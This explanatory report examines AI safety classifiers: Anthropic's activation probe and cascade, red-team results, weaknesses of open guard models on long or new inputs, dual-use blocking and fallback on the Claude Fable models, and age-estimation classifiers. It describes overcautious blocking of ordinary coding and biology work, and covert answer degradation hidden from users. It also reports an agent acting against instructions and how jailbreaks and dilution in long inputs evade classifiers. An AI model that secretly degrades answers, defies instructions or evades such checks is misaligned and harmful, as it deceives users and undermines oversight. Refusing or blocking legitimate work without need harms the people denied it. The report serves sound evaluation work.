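The final version replaces the small classifier with something far cheaper. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here, a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The result, z, is a logit, which converts directly to a probability. A logit of 0 means 50 percent, and 2 means about 88 percent. Since Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

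A simple probe performed poorly for two reasons. First, a single odd token could score high enough to get a whole harmless response flagged, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Second, the training labels applied to entire exchanges, and a harmful exchange can open exactly as a harmless one does. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give those shared openings higher scores. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe could still give harmless openings low scores.

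With both changes, the probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded attacks. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In the production system, the probe checks every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku-based classifier, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

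Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, which is about a 5 percent probability of harm. The combined logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44 percent. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the combined logit is 0.65, or about 66 percent. Neither stage decides an escalated case alone, and a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score.

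Combining safeguards helps only if they make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Pairing the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, even though one of those two needed far more compute than the probe. This comparison used real safeguards and the attacks they were meant to stop, unlike the studies of language models' exam answers.

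### What the 2026 figures measure

Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means the system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Out of a million queries, that is about 55,000 escalated and 500 flagged for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99 percent of what reached it.

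The table compares the four designs. Its first row is a newer build of the 2025 system.

| Design | Classifier computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
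| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system's clearest improvement is that it needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add about 1 percent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

In the table, which gives refusals as a share of production traffic, the final design's rate is about a third lower than the 2025 design's and slightly higher than those of the two intermediate designs. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87 percent by comparing the 0.05 percent with the original system's 0.38 percent, but the older figure was the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Even the table's figures come from different periods and different Claude models.

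Anthropic's post also describes the 0.05 percent as the refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper, it is the share of all production queries that the system refused, rightly or wrongly. The base-rate formula implies that most of those refusals could still be mistakes, because real weapons requests are presumably very rare. The average doesn't show how often the system refuses a small group such as toxicologists. The paper doesn't update the 26 percent figure for graduate-level chemistry, though an update would be useful because the probe produces extra flags on harmless science.

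The evidence on attacks is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which for this test meant getting answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. If the system were no better than the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of revealing one or none. If it were only as good as the exchange classifier, that chance would be about 48 percent. Both calculations assume that discoveries come independently and at a steady rate. The result is therefore some evidence that the system is better than the 2025 design, but hardly any evidence that it is better than the exchange classifier.

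Red-teaming also can't show that no universal jailbreak exists, only that the testers didn't find one in the time they had. The two-stage cascade had passed the same test, but experts outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Independent tests of open classifiers

Several companies and institutes publish safety classifiers that anyone can download, and outside researchers have tested them on a wider range of inputs. Most of these classifiers cover many kinds of harm, from hate speech to weapons, so their error rates don't apply to Anthropic's narrower classifiers. The tests can still show which inputs classifiers tend to misjudge.

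A classifier may misjudge harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two open classifiers on 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless requests chosen to look suspicious and 100 ordinary requests.

| Classifier | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless look-alikes blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 100 | 78 | 13 |
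| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 81 | 10 | 1 |

WildGuard blocked every harmful request, partly because it blocked most requests that look dangerous. Llama Guard missed 19 harmful requests but blocked almost none of the harmless ones that look dangerous. Even the ordinary requests here came from OR-Bench, which is designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so everyday traffic would probably trigger fewer blocks. When Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds for their second 2025 system, they allowed refusals on the same benchmark to rise by at most 5 percentage points.

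A classifier may also score well on harmful requests because the test prompts were in its training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open classifiers on prompts from public collections and on 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 34 percent of the new ones. The accuracy of one IBM classifier fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some classifiers were trained on the public prompts. Another possible explanation is that the new prompts were harder, since many presented harmful requests as academic research or corporate work. Only ten of the new prompts were harmless, so the 34 percent mostly reflects how many harmful requests Qwen3Guard-8B caught.

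A more systematic failure is that classifiers miss harmful text in long inputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) embedded harmful and harmless texts in neutral Wikipedia passages to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 classifier configurations, the share of harmful texts detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs, while the share of harmless texts correctly recognised fell by about 1 point. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86 percent to almost zero. The most resistant classifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, fell from 84 to 69 percent.

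To test whether length itself was the problem, the researchers filled the same space with copies of the harmful text. Detection then fell by only 18 points, which suggests that most of the original loss came from dilution by harmless text. The classifiers' internal attention to the harmful part shrank as the surrounding text grew.

One remedy is to divide a long input into chunks and check each one. With settings adjusted for length, this improved the average performance of six classifiers by 22 percent, but each extra chunk adds a chance of a false alarm.

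Long inputs are normal on commercial services. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues took from Claude.ai, the average input was about 19,300 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues trimmed their recorded attacks to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers, so they did not test probes on much longer inputs in that comparison.

Classifier performance also varies with language, although not always in the expected direction. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using texts checked by native speakers. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it ranked harmful texts above harmless ones across all possible thresholds. Scores averaged 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

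Local knowledge seemed to be a bigger obstacle than language. GPT-4o scored 95 on general prompts in English but 65 on English prompts that asked for content that broke local customs or rules. Some of the gap may come from the different mix of examples in the two sets, and human annotators also disagreed more about the cultural material.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open classifiers on English and Chinese prompts, and 17 did slightly or clearly better on the Chinese ones. The exception was Llama Guard 4, whose score on a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms fell from 69 in English to 57 in Chinese. An operator therefore can't assume that a classifier works best in English, or that its results in one language predict its results in another. Most of the 18 also did worse on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer than on prompts, which matters for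 any service that displays that reasoning.

All of these scores depend on someone's decision about which texts are harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open classifier modelled on Anthropic's approach, argues that a common English benchmark labels many harmless prompts as harmful. A classifier that correctly allows them then appears to have missed an attack. A classifier's developer has an interest in blaming the benchmark, but people do disagree about which prompts are harmful, and other developers have designed their products to account for this.

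The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels texts safe, unsafe or "controversial", meaning that their safety depends on context or policy. An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the shortest inputs in Chen and colleagues' test, one version of Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 88 percent of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 15 percent of harmless ones. In loose mode, it caught 57 percent and wrongly flagged 4 percent.

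## Drawing the line on dual-use requests, and what happens to a flagged one

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations that defend important software, and as Claude Fable 5, for the general public. Both have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 also has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). In those areas, the classifiers largely determine how much of the model's ability the public can use.

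Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The figure counts sessions, which can each contain many requests, and it includes fallbacks that Anthropic intended. It also averages over very different users. Someone who used Fable 5 to edit contracts might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen one for most questions about their work.

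### From clearly harmless to clearly harmful

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, mainly by how much they offer attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
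| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging a power supply | Block |

The safety margin consists of requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose even though they are probably harmless. It covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one.

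As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the margin also limits what an attacker gains from a minor jailbreak. If a trick gets a request only slightly past the classifier, the help it unlocks is still within the margin and probably harmless. The attacker needs a much better trick to get a working exploit.

The categories depend on the activity, regardless of who is asking. The prohibited list includes evading antivirus software and copying stolen data out of a network, although Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques. If a hospital's security team asks for help using one to test its own defenses and Fable 5 blocks the request, the classifier has worked as intended. Anthropic would not count the block as a false positive, and it isn't a wrong denial either, because the rule prohibits the request. Even a perfect classifier would block it unless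 Anthropic exempted verified professionals.

The same request can also go from high-risk to low-risk when a rival releases a better model, because Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws only if other widely available models couldn't find them. The classifier also has to judge how hard a flaw will be to find before anyone has found it, and the request may contain few clues.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

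Earlier Claude models had classifiers that blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it stopped relying on these alone because well-resourced attackers might seek help with dangerous research that doesn't mention weapons, and because the new model was much better at real scientific work.

One of its tests concerned adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Without explicit training for the task, it did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help a doctor deliver a treatment or help an attacker design a dangerous virus.

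In a second test, Anthropic checked whether the model could make up for missing expertise. The company paired three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists with people skilled at using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

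Six teams are too few to show that the model can replace a specialist. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Legitimate biology can also look dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Similarly, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure drop sharply.

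Anthropic launched with almost all biology blocked because it estimated that spending longer training a classifier to separate everyday biology from dangerous biology would delay the release by weeks or months. Even a question about a blood test could go to the older model. The company knew there would be many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

### What a fall in blocks can mean

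On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Such a reduction can have several causes, which affect safety differently.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 biology requests a day, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are ones the company means to restrict. After an update, it flags only 150. The table shows three changes that could produce this result.

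| Change | Harmless requests flagged | Restricted requests flagged | Formerly restricted requests now answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| The classifier separates the two groups better | 52 | 98 | 2, by mistake |
| The company raises the threshold | 90 | 60 | 40, by mistake |
| The company restricts fewer topics | 100 | 50 | 50, on purpose |

Each of the three updates cuts flags by 85 percent. Making the classifier better at distinguishing restricted requests from permitted ones barely reduces protection, while raising the threshold leads to 40 wrong grants. Restricting fewer topics produces no errors under the company's new definition, but attackers can use the newly permitted answers as easily as researchers can. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to know how many restricted requests the classifier still catches and whether the definition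 of "restricted" has changed.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's written rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. It says the new version is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that it moved the boundary to let more harmless requests through. Fable 5 can now help with lab results, symptoms, biology lessons and more clinical work. It still diverts dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

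Much of the reduction probably weakened protection very little, since the launch classifier had blocked questions that hardly anyone would consider dangerous. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But it didn't say how often this happened before or after the update, so wrong grants could have increased slightly while wrong denials fell a lot.

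Progress was less steady in cybersecurity. A classifier that Anthropic added at the start of July, after the government had forced it to suspend the model, flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reported the company's claim that Fable 5.1, released on September 1, cut cybersecurity false positives by 60 percent.

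Some of that improvement comes from a change in the rules, which didn't require a more accurate classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, everyone can use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that users run, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Fable 5 was meant to block a programmer's request to search their own source code for an unusually well-hidden flaw, while Fable 5.1 is meant to allow it.

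Anthropic also ran several models' safeguards on the same material, and the results suggest that Fable 5.1's classifiers are better at telling harmful use from harmless use. They achieved the maximum score on a test of harmful hacking requests. In another test, which used real sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that a language model had judged to be purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer sessions than Fable 5 had, though more than the less capable Opus 5.

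Both tests have limits. A classifier with the maximum score on a set of examples may still miss harder ones. The defensive sessions also depended on a language model's judgement, and if that model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, the test will underestimate the classifier's errors.

Fable 5.2, the current version, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. If these were the only two kinds of block, these figures imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned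 cybersecurity.

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* says it also blocks some kinds of vulnerability research on compiled programs. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes the hacking safeguards as similar to those on Opus 5.5, a less restricted model. Some of the 60 percent may therefore reflect another change in what Anthropic permits.

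The biology figures can be roughly combined because Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. An 85 percent cut followed by a 40 percent cut leaves about 9 percent of the original fallbacks, assuming people ask similar questions and the tests were comparable. The two 60 percent figures for cybersecurity can't be combined this way, because the first refers to false positives and the second to all blocks, including correct ones.

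Press coverage often blurs that difference. The headline of Le Goff's article, *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, refers to a 55 percent fall in false positives, but the text correctly describes a fall in blocks during the company's own tests. Le Goff points out that users can't infer from this how likely their requests are to be refused.

The announcements give percentages, but none of them is an error rate. A 60 percent reduction could mean the false-alarm rate for security researchers fell from 50 percent to 20 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. The announcements don't give the share of harmless live requests that Fable flags, the share of harmful ones it misses, or the share of its flags that are correct. They also don't give separate rates for biologists or security professionals, the people most likely to be affected.

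### What fallback changes

With fallback, a harmless user who triggers the classifier loses only the difference between a stronger answer and a weaker one. Call that loss F, which is normally smaller than D, the cost of an outright refusal. But the weaker model may also help attackers. If W is the expected damage from its answer to a harmful request, diverting the request prevents only G − W of the damage that the stronger model would have caused. The service should then:

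divert if p > F / (F + G − W)

With D at $5 and G at $1,000, as before, a service that can only refuse has a threshold of 0.5 percent. If falling back to a weaker model costs a harmless user only $1, and that model is no use to attackers, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. A wider safety margin is justified in that case because wrongly flagging a harmless user costs them less.

If the weaker model would cause $900 of the $1,000 in damage, the threshold rises to about 1 percent. If it is just as dangerous as the stronger model, diverting achieves nothing. A moderately dangerous weaker model can also make refusal the better choice for highly suspicious requests. With W at $100, refusal becomes better once a request is about 4 percent likely to be harmful. The Opus models have their own safeguards, which may refuse a request that Fable has diverted.

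Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8, because its classifiers consistently fired in the company's tests of hacking ability and Opus 4.8 did the tasks instead. The argument fails for any harmful request the classifiers miss. The comparison is also with a model already on the market, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.8's help is safe.

The choice of fallback model therefore matters. Flagged biology requests originally went to Opus 4.8, but by August they went to the newer Opus 5, which made a wrong denial less harmful. Flagged hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8, even those sent to Fable 5.2, probably because newer Opus models are better at hacking. In a test based on known Firefox crashes, with some of the browser's usual defences missing, Opus 5 built full exploits in 131 of 250 trials.

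Some outside tests suggest how much a fallback lowers performance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6 percent for the tasks it diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate was 22.0 percent, which implies that about 15 percent of tasks were diverted. The gap of about 5 points is only a rough guide to the fallback's effect, because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the others.

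The loss was much larger on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, where Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent. Switching to a slightly weaker model would not normally cause such a large drop. If the testers counted every blocked question as wrong, the classifiers would have blocked about 40 percent of the questions.

Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software call the model, still get an outright refusal when a request is blocked, unless they set up fallback themselves. Without fallback, a blocked request returns code 200 and a reason for stopping, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Since 200 is the standard web code for success, a program that checks only the code could mistake a refusal for a completed answer.

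In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged conversation automatically falls back to Opus and stays there until the user switches back. The original request remains in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before returning to the original model. If users turn automatic switching off, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or choose another model.

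The cause of a flag may be hard to find because it can be in a file or a search result instead of the user's message. Suppose someone asks Fable to summarise a folder of reports, one of which describes a computer virus. If that report causes a flag, rewording the request won't help.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that are blocked before the model produces any output. It does this for blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, but not in other categories, including cybersecurity. It says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that the three charged categories had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

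If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and the text already produced, whatever the category. When Opus takes over, the user pays separately for its answer, although Anthropic credits some of the cost of reprocessing the conversation.

Charging for blocked requests makes repeated attacks more expensive, but harmless users whom the classifier misjudges also pay. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request with 20,000 tokens of input would cost about 20 cents, which is little for one question but could add up for a laboratory running thousands of automated requests.

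### Whether to tell the user

When OpenAI rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, it at first notified users only in a test version of its command-line program. It promised to add the notices to its other programs within days. In the meantime, someone using another program could have received an answer from the older model without realising it, although API logs recorded which model had answered.

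OpenAI warned that its monitors might flag legitimate security work and even activity unrelated to security. It asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but, like Anthropic, gave no false-alarm rate.

Anthropic deliberately hid one of Fable 5's restrictions. At launch, when the model detected a request about frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large language model, it gave a weakened answer without telling the user. The original system card, quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, states that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

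The table compares this with the other ways of handling a flag.

| Response to a flag | What a wrongly flagged user gets | What the user can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (Fable 5 through the API, by default) | No answer | That a classifier blocked the request, and the category |
| Visible fallback (Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps) | An answer from an Opus model | That the model changed, and which one answered |
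| Rerouting (GPT-5.3-Codex) | An answer from GPT-5.2 | Which model answered, from API logs or a notice where available |
| Hidden degradation (Fable 5 at launch, since withdrawn) | A deliberately weakened answer | Nothing from the response itself |

Anthropic restricted these requests because it worried about helping other companies build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the people most willing to break the rules would ignore the ban, so Anthropic hid the restriction.

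Anthropic kept the safeguards hidden because visible ones are easier to work around, according to a statement from its developer account reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. An attacker who sees a notice knows the classifier has fired and can keep rewording the request until it doesn't. If the answer is only worse than it should be, the attacker may not realize there is a safeguard to work around.

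But the same secrecy prevents an innocent user from correcting the classifier's mistake. A misjudged researcher might spend weeks debugging poor code, with no reason to rephrase the request, appeal or switch to another model. Secrecy also affects people the classifier never flags, because anyone working on AI has to wonder whether a bad answer is an ordinary failure or a deliberate one.

Critics objected within hours of the release. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, calling it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

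Other criticisms would apply even if the restriction were fully visible. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while obstructing everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the effect on scientists who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said that the restriction was narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

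The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model with a notice, as in the other areas. This answers the objection to secrecy, but Fable 5 and 5.1 still divert certain work on distributed training, AI chip design and low-level software for some non-standard chips.

Anthropic warned that the change would cause more false positives until the classifiers improved, because it had to compensate for attackers now being able to see when they had been caught. But anyone wrongly denied would know and could report the mistake. A visible switch to Opus is also less harmful to someone doing legitimate work than an answer that Anthropic has secretly made worse.

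Developers remained suspicious after the policy ended. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning work, which Anthropic denied. One developer reported that an image model built with Claude's help was still producing broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while a model built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon was producing clean ones after 4,000. This comparison is weak evidence of sabotage, because models with different designs can differ this much without it.

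Jake Kozloski, the head of a dating company, had asked Gemini to check whether Claude had sabotaged his company's code, which was a leading question. According to a timeline he later published from work logs, Claude's agents removed members' skin-tone preferences despite instructions to keep them. If the timeline is accurate, this was a serious failure, but it looks like the agents' own misjudgement rather than a hidden response to a classifier. A user who sees only the finished code would struggle to tell which had happened.

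For Fable 5.2, Anthropic also limited some AI research abilities during training. Help Net Security reports that these include improving language model architectures and optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and that the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 at them. This limit doesn't rely on a classifier that can misfire, and a jailbreak can't restore an ability the model never learned. But it applies to everyone, including vetted users of Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model.

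### Blocked work or a delayed release

People complained most often that Fable 5 blocked ordinary work. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reported that security researchers had triggered its filters with simple tasks such as analysing code. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

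Later versions made similar mistakes. TecnoAndroid describes Fable 5.1 classing a request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk activity and diverting it, even though Fable had set up the cloud account itself. Le Goff mentions an independent test in which Fable 5.2 switched models when asked for a plan to make an application more secure, a defensive task.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argued that critics of the launch were comparing Fable 5 with an unrestricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic was never going to offer the public. In his view, the realistic alternative to getting Opus for 5 percent of requests was getting it for all of them. He wanted Anthropic to cut the 5 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, but he understood why it had put catching dangerous requests first.

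Anthropic's earlier behaviour supports this. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, only to selected organisations because it lacked safeguards strong enough for a public release. Opus 4.8 also remained available on the same terms, so nobody had to accept Fable 5's higher price or its requirement that Anthropic keep users' data for 30 days.

However, the release helped some users more than others. Programmers outside security got a much better model with few interruptions, while biologists gained almost nothing at work because most biology questions went to the model they already had. The biologists were no worse off, unless they had paid extra for Fable 5 without expecting this.

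Mowshowitz's argument supports releasing Fable 5 with a wide margin rather than not releasing it at all, but it doesn't show how wide the margin had to be. Anthropic announced the 85 percent cut in biology fallbacks 59 days after the launch, and the model was unavailable for nearly three weeks of that time. Waiting for the better classifier would have spared biology users most of the early fallbacks, but everyone else would have waited about two months for the model.

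## Estimating a user's age, and how often the estimate is wrong

A tester who knows users' true ages can count an age classifier's mistakes, but the classifier is still hard to build. A service that doesn't ask for a document has to judge age from what people do, write, say or look like, and these vary widely among people of the same age.

Account behaviour is the least precise of these signals. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* uses "age inference" for methods that draw on existing information about a user rather than physical features. Some of this information can be strong evidence, since the owner of an account opened 15 years ago is very unlikely to be 14. Topics and hours of use are much weaker evidence, because a teacher may ask about homework every evening, and a tablet that a family shares has no single user whose age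 the service could infer.

Outsiders may not know which signal a company uses to infer age. *Part A*, the main report of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, described Snap's system as using biometric information, but an erratum later corrected this to behavioural information. Few error rates for age inference are public, apart from a reported 12 percent for ChatGPT's system. The evidence on estimating age from text, voices and faces is much better.

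### Clues in a conversation

Mentions of a curfew or a school timetable suggest that a user is young, and mentions of a mortgage suggest that they are older, but only when the user is describing their own current life. A mother worried about her son's exams and an adult remembering school both use much the same words as a student.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around these traps, with 8,328 dialogues in Chinese. About half are conversations about personal troubles, which the researchers generated from anonymised posts by people seeking help. The rest are study conversations based on school textbooks, adult courses and professional exams. Many of the adults are deliberately similar to minors, such as university students or young adults whose problems resemble a teenager's.

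The training and validation dialogues contain explicit signs of the speaker's stage of life, but the 1,665 test dialogues contain no direct statement of age or stage. A classifier that has only learned to spot statements like "I'm in eighth grade" will therefore do badly on them.

The researchers' system has an ordinary language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, follow a fixed procedure. The model has to attach each clue to a particular person, quote the passage that supports it and record any clues that point the other way. It also receives up to three similar training cases for comparison, but isn't allowed to treat them as evidence about the current speaker.

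The table compares this system with the same model given a single detailed prompt and with two smaller classifiers trained on the explicit dialogues. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| System | Minors caught | Flags that were correct | Adults wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 90.4% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Same model, single prompt | 88.2% | 83.2% | 17.9% |
| Trained Chinese text classifier | 63.6% | 67.4% | 30.8% |
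| Trained safety classifier | 52.8% | 89.6% | 6.1% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average precision of 95.7 out of 100, which is 7.60 points higher than with the single prompt. Average precision measures how well the scores rank minors above adults. F1, which combines the first two columns, rose 6.37 points to 92.0. Most of the gain went to adults, whose wrong denials fell by about two-thirds. The share of minors the system missed fell only from 11.8 to 9.6 percent.

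Minors make up half of the test set, a share that few general services would have. If minors made up 10 percent of users and the error rates stayed the same, about 62 percent of flags would be correct, instead of 93.6 percent.

When the model finds too little evidence, the procedure fails open and labels the speaker "not a minor". A 13-year-old who only asks for help with a spreadsheet therefore gets the same label as an adult. The researchers acknowledge that the label doesn't verify adulthood, and suggest that a real service could ask for clarification or apply a more cautious policy. In the same case, ChatGPT's rule would default to the teenage version.

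The system also has to decide when to estimate a user's age, since profiling everyone would be intrusive. In a separate test of 192 requests, it started the check in 86 percent of the cases that called for one. If failures to start the check were independent of errors in the age estimate, the two stages together would catch about 78 percent of minors. This figure is rough because the two tests used different material.

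Some conversations are hard for anyone to judge. Fifty adults read 40 of the test dialogues, most of them chosen for difficulty, and were right 73 percent of the time on average. On the five borderline dialogues they scored 55 percent, barely better than guessing. The full system scored 60, 78 and 65 percent in three runs on the same 40 dialogues, so its answer on a difficult dialogue can change from run to run.

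All these results come from synthetic conversations. A model writing dialogue for a 15-year-old character may add clues to the character's age, whereas real teenagers may give none or pretend to be older. The researchers tested the system only in Chinese, and they say the results don't establish how it would perform on a real platform.

### What a voice adds

Young children often talk to AI systems instead of typing. Their voices carry information that a transcript loses, such as pitch and articulation. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models that accept audio can use this information to estimate a speaker's age.

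The researchers took recordings from two collections of American children's speech. One has 28 children aged 5 to 10 talking to a voice assistant, in clips of about six seconds. The other was recorded in classrooms, and the researchers sampled 250 children from it, aged roughly 8 to 11. They used clips of about 30 seconds from these children, as well as versions cut to six seconds. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and its successor gpt-audio, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni.

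For each clip, the researchers asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were. They asked each question three times. Since every child was under 13, any "yes" about a child was a wrong grant. No law or earlier study gave an acceptable error rate, so the researchers set their own limits of 5 percent for the first question and 1 percent for the second.

The table shows how often each model classified a child as over 13. The figure in brackets is the share of children classified that way at least once.

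| Recordings | Gemini | GPT-4o Audio Preview | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–10, scripted | 3.6% (10.7%) | – | 23.8% (50.0%) |
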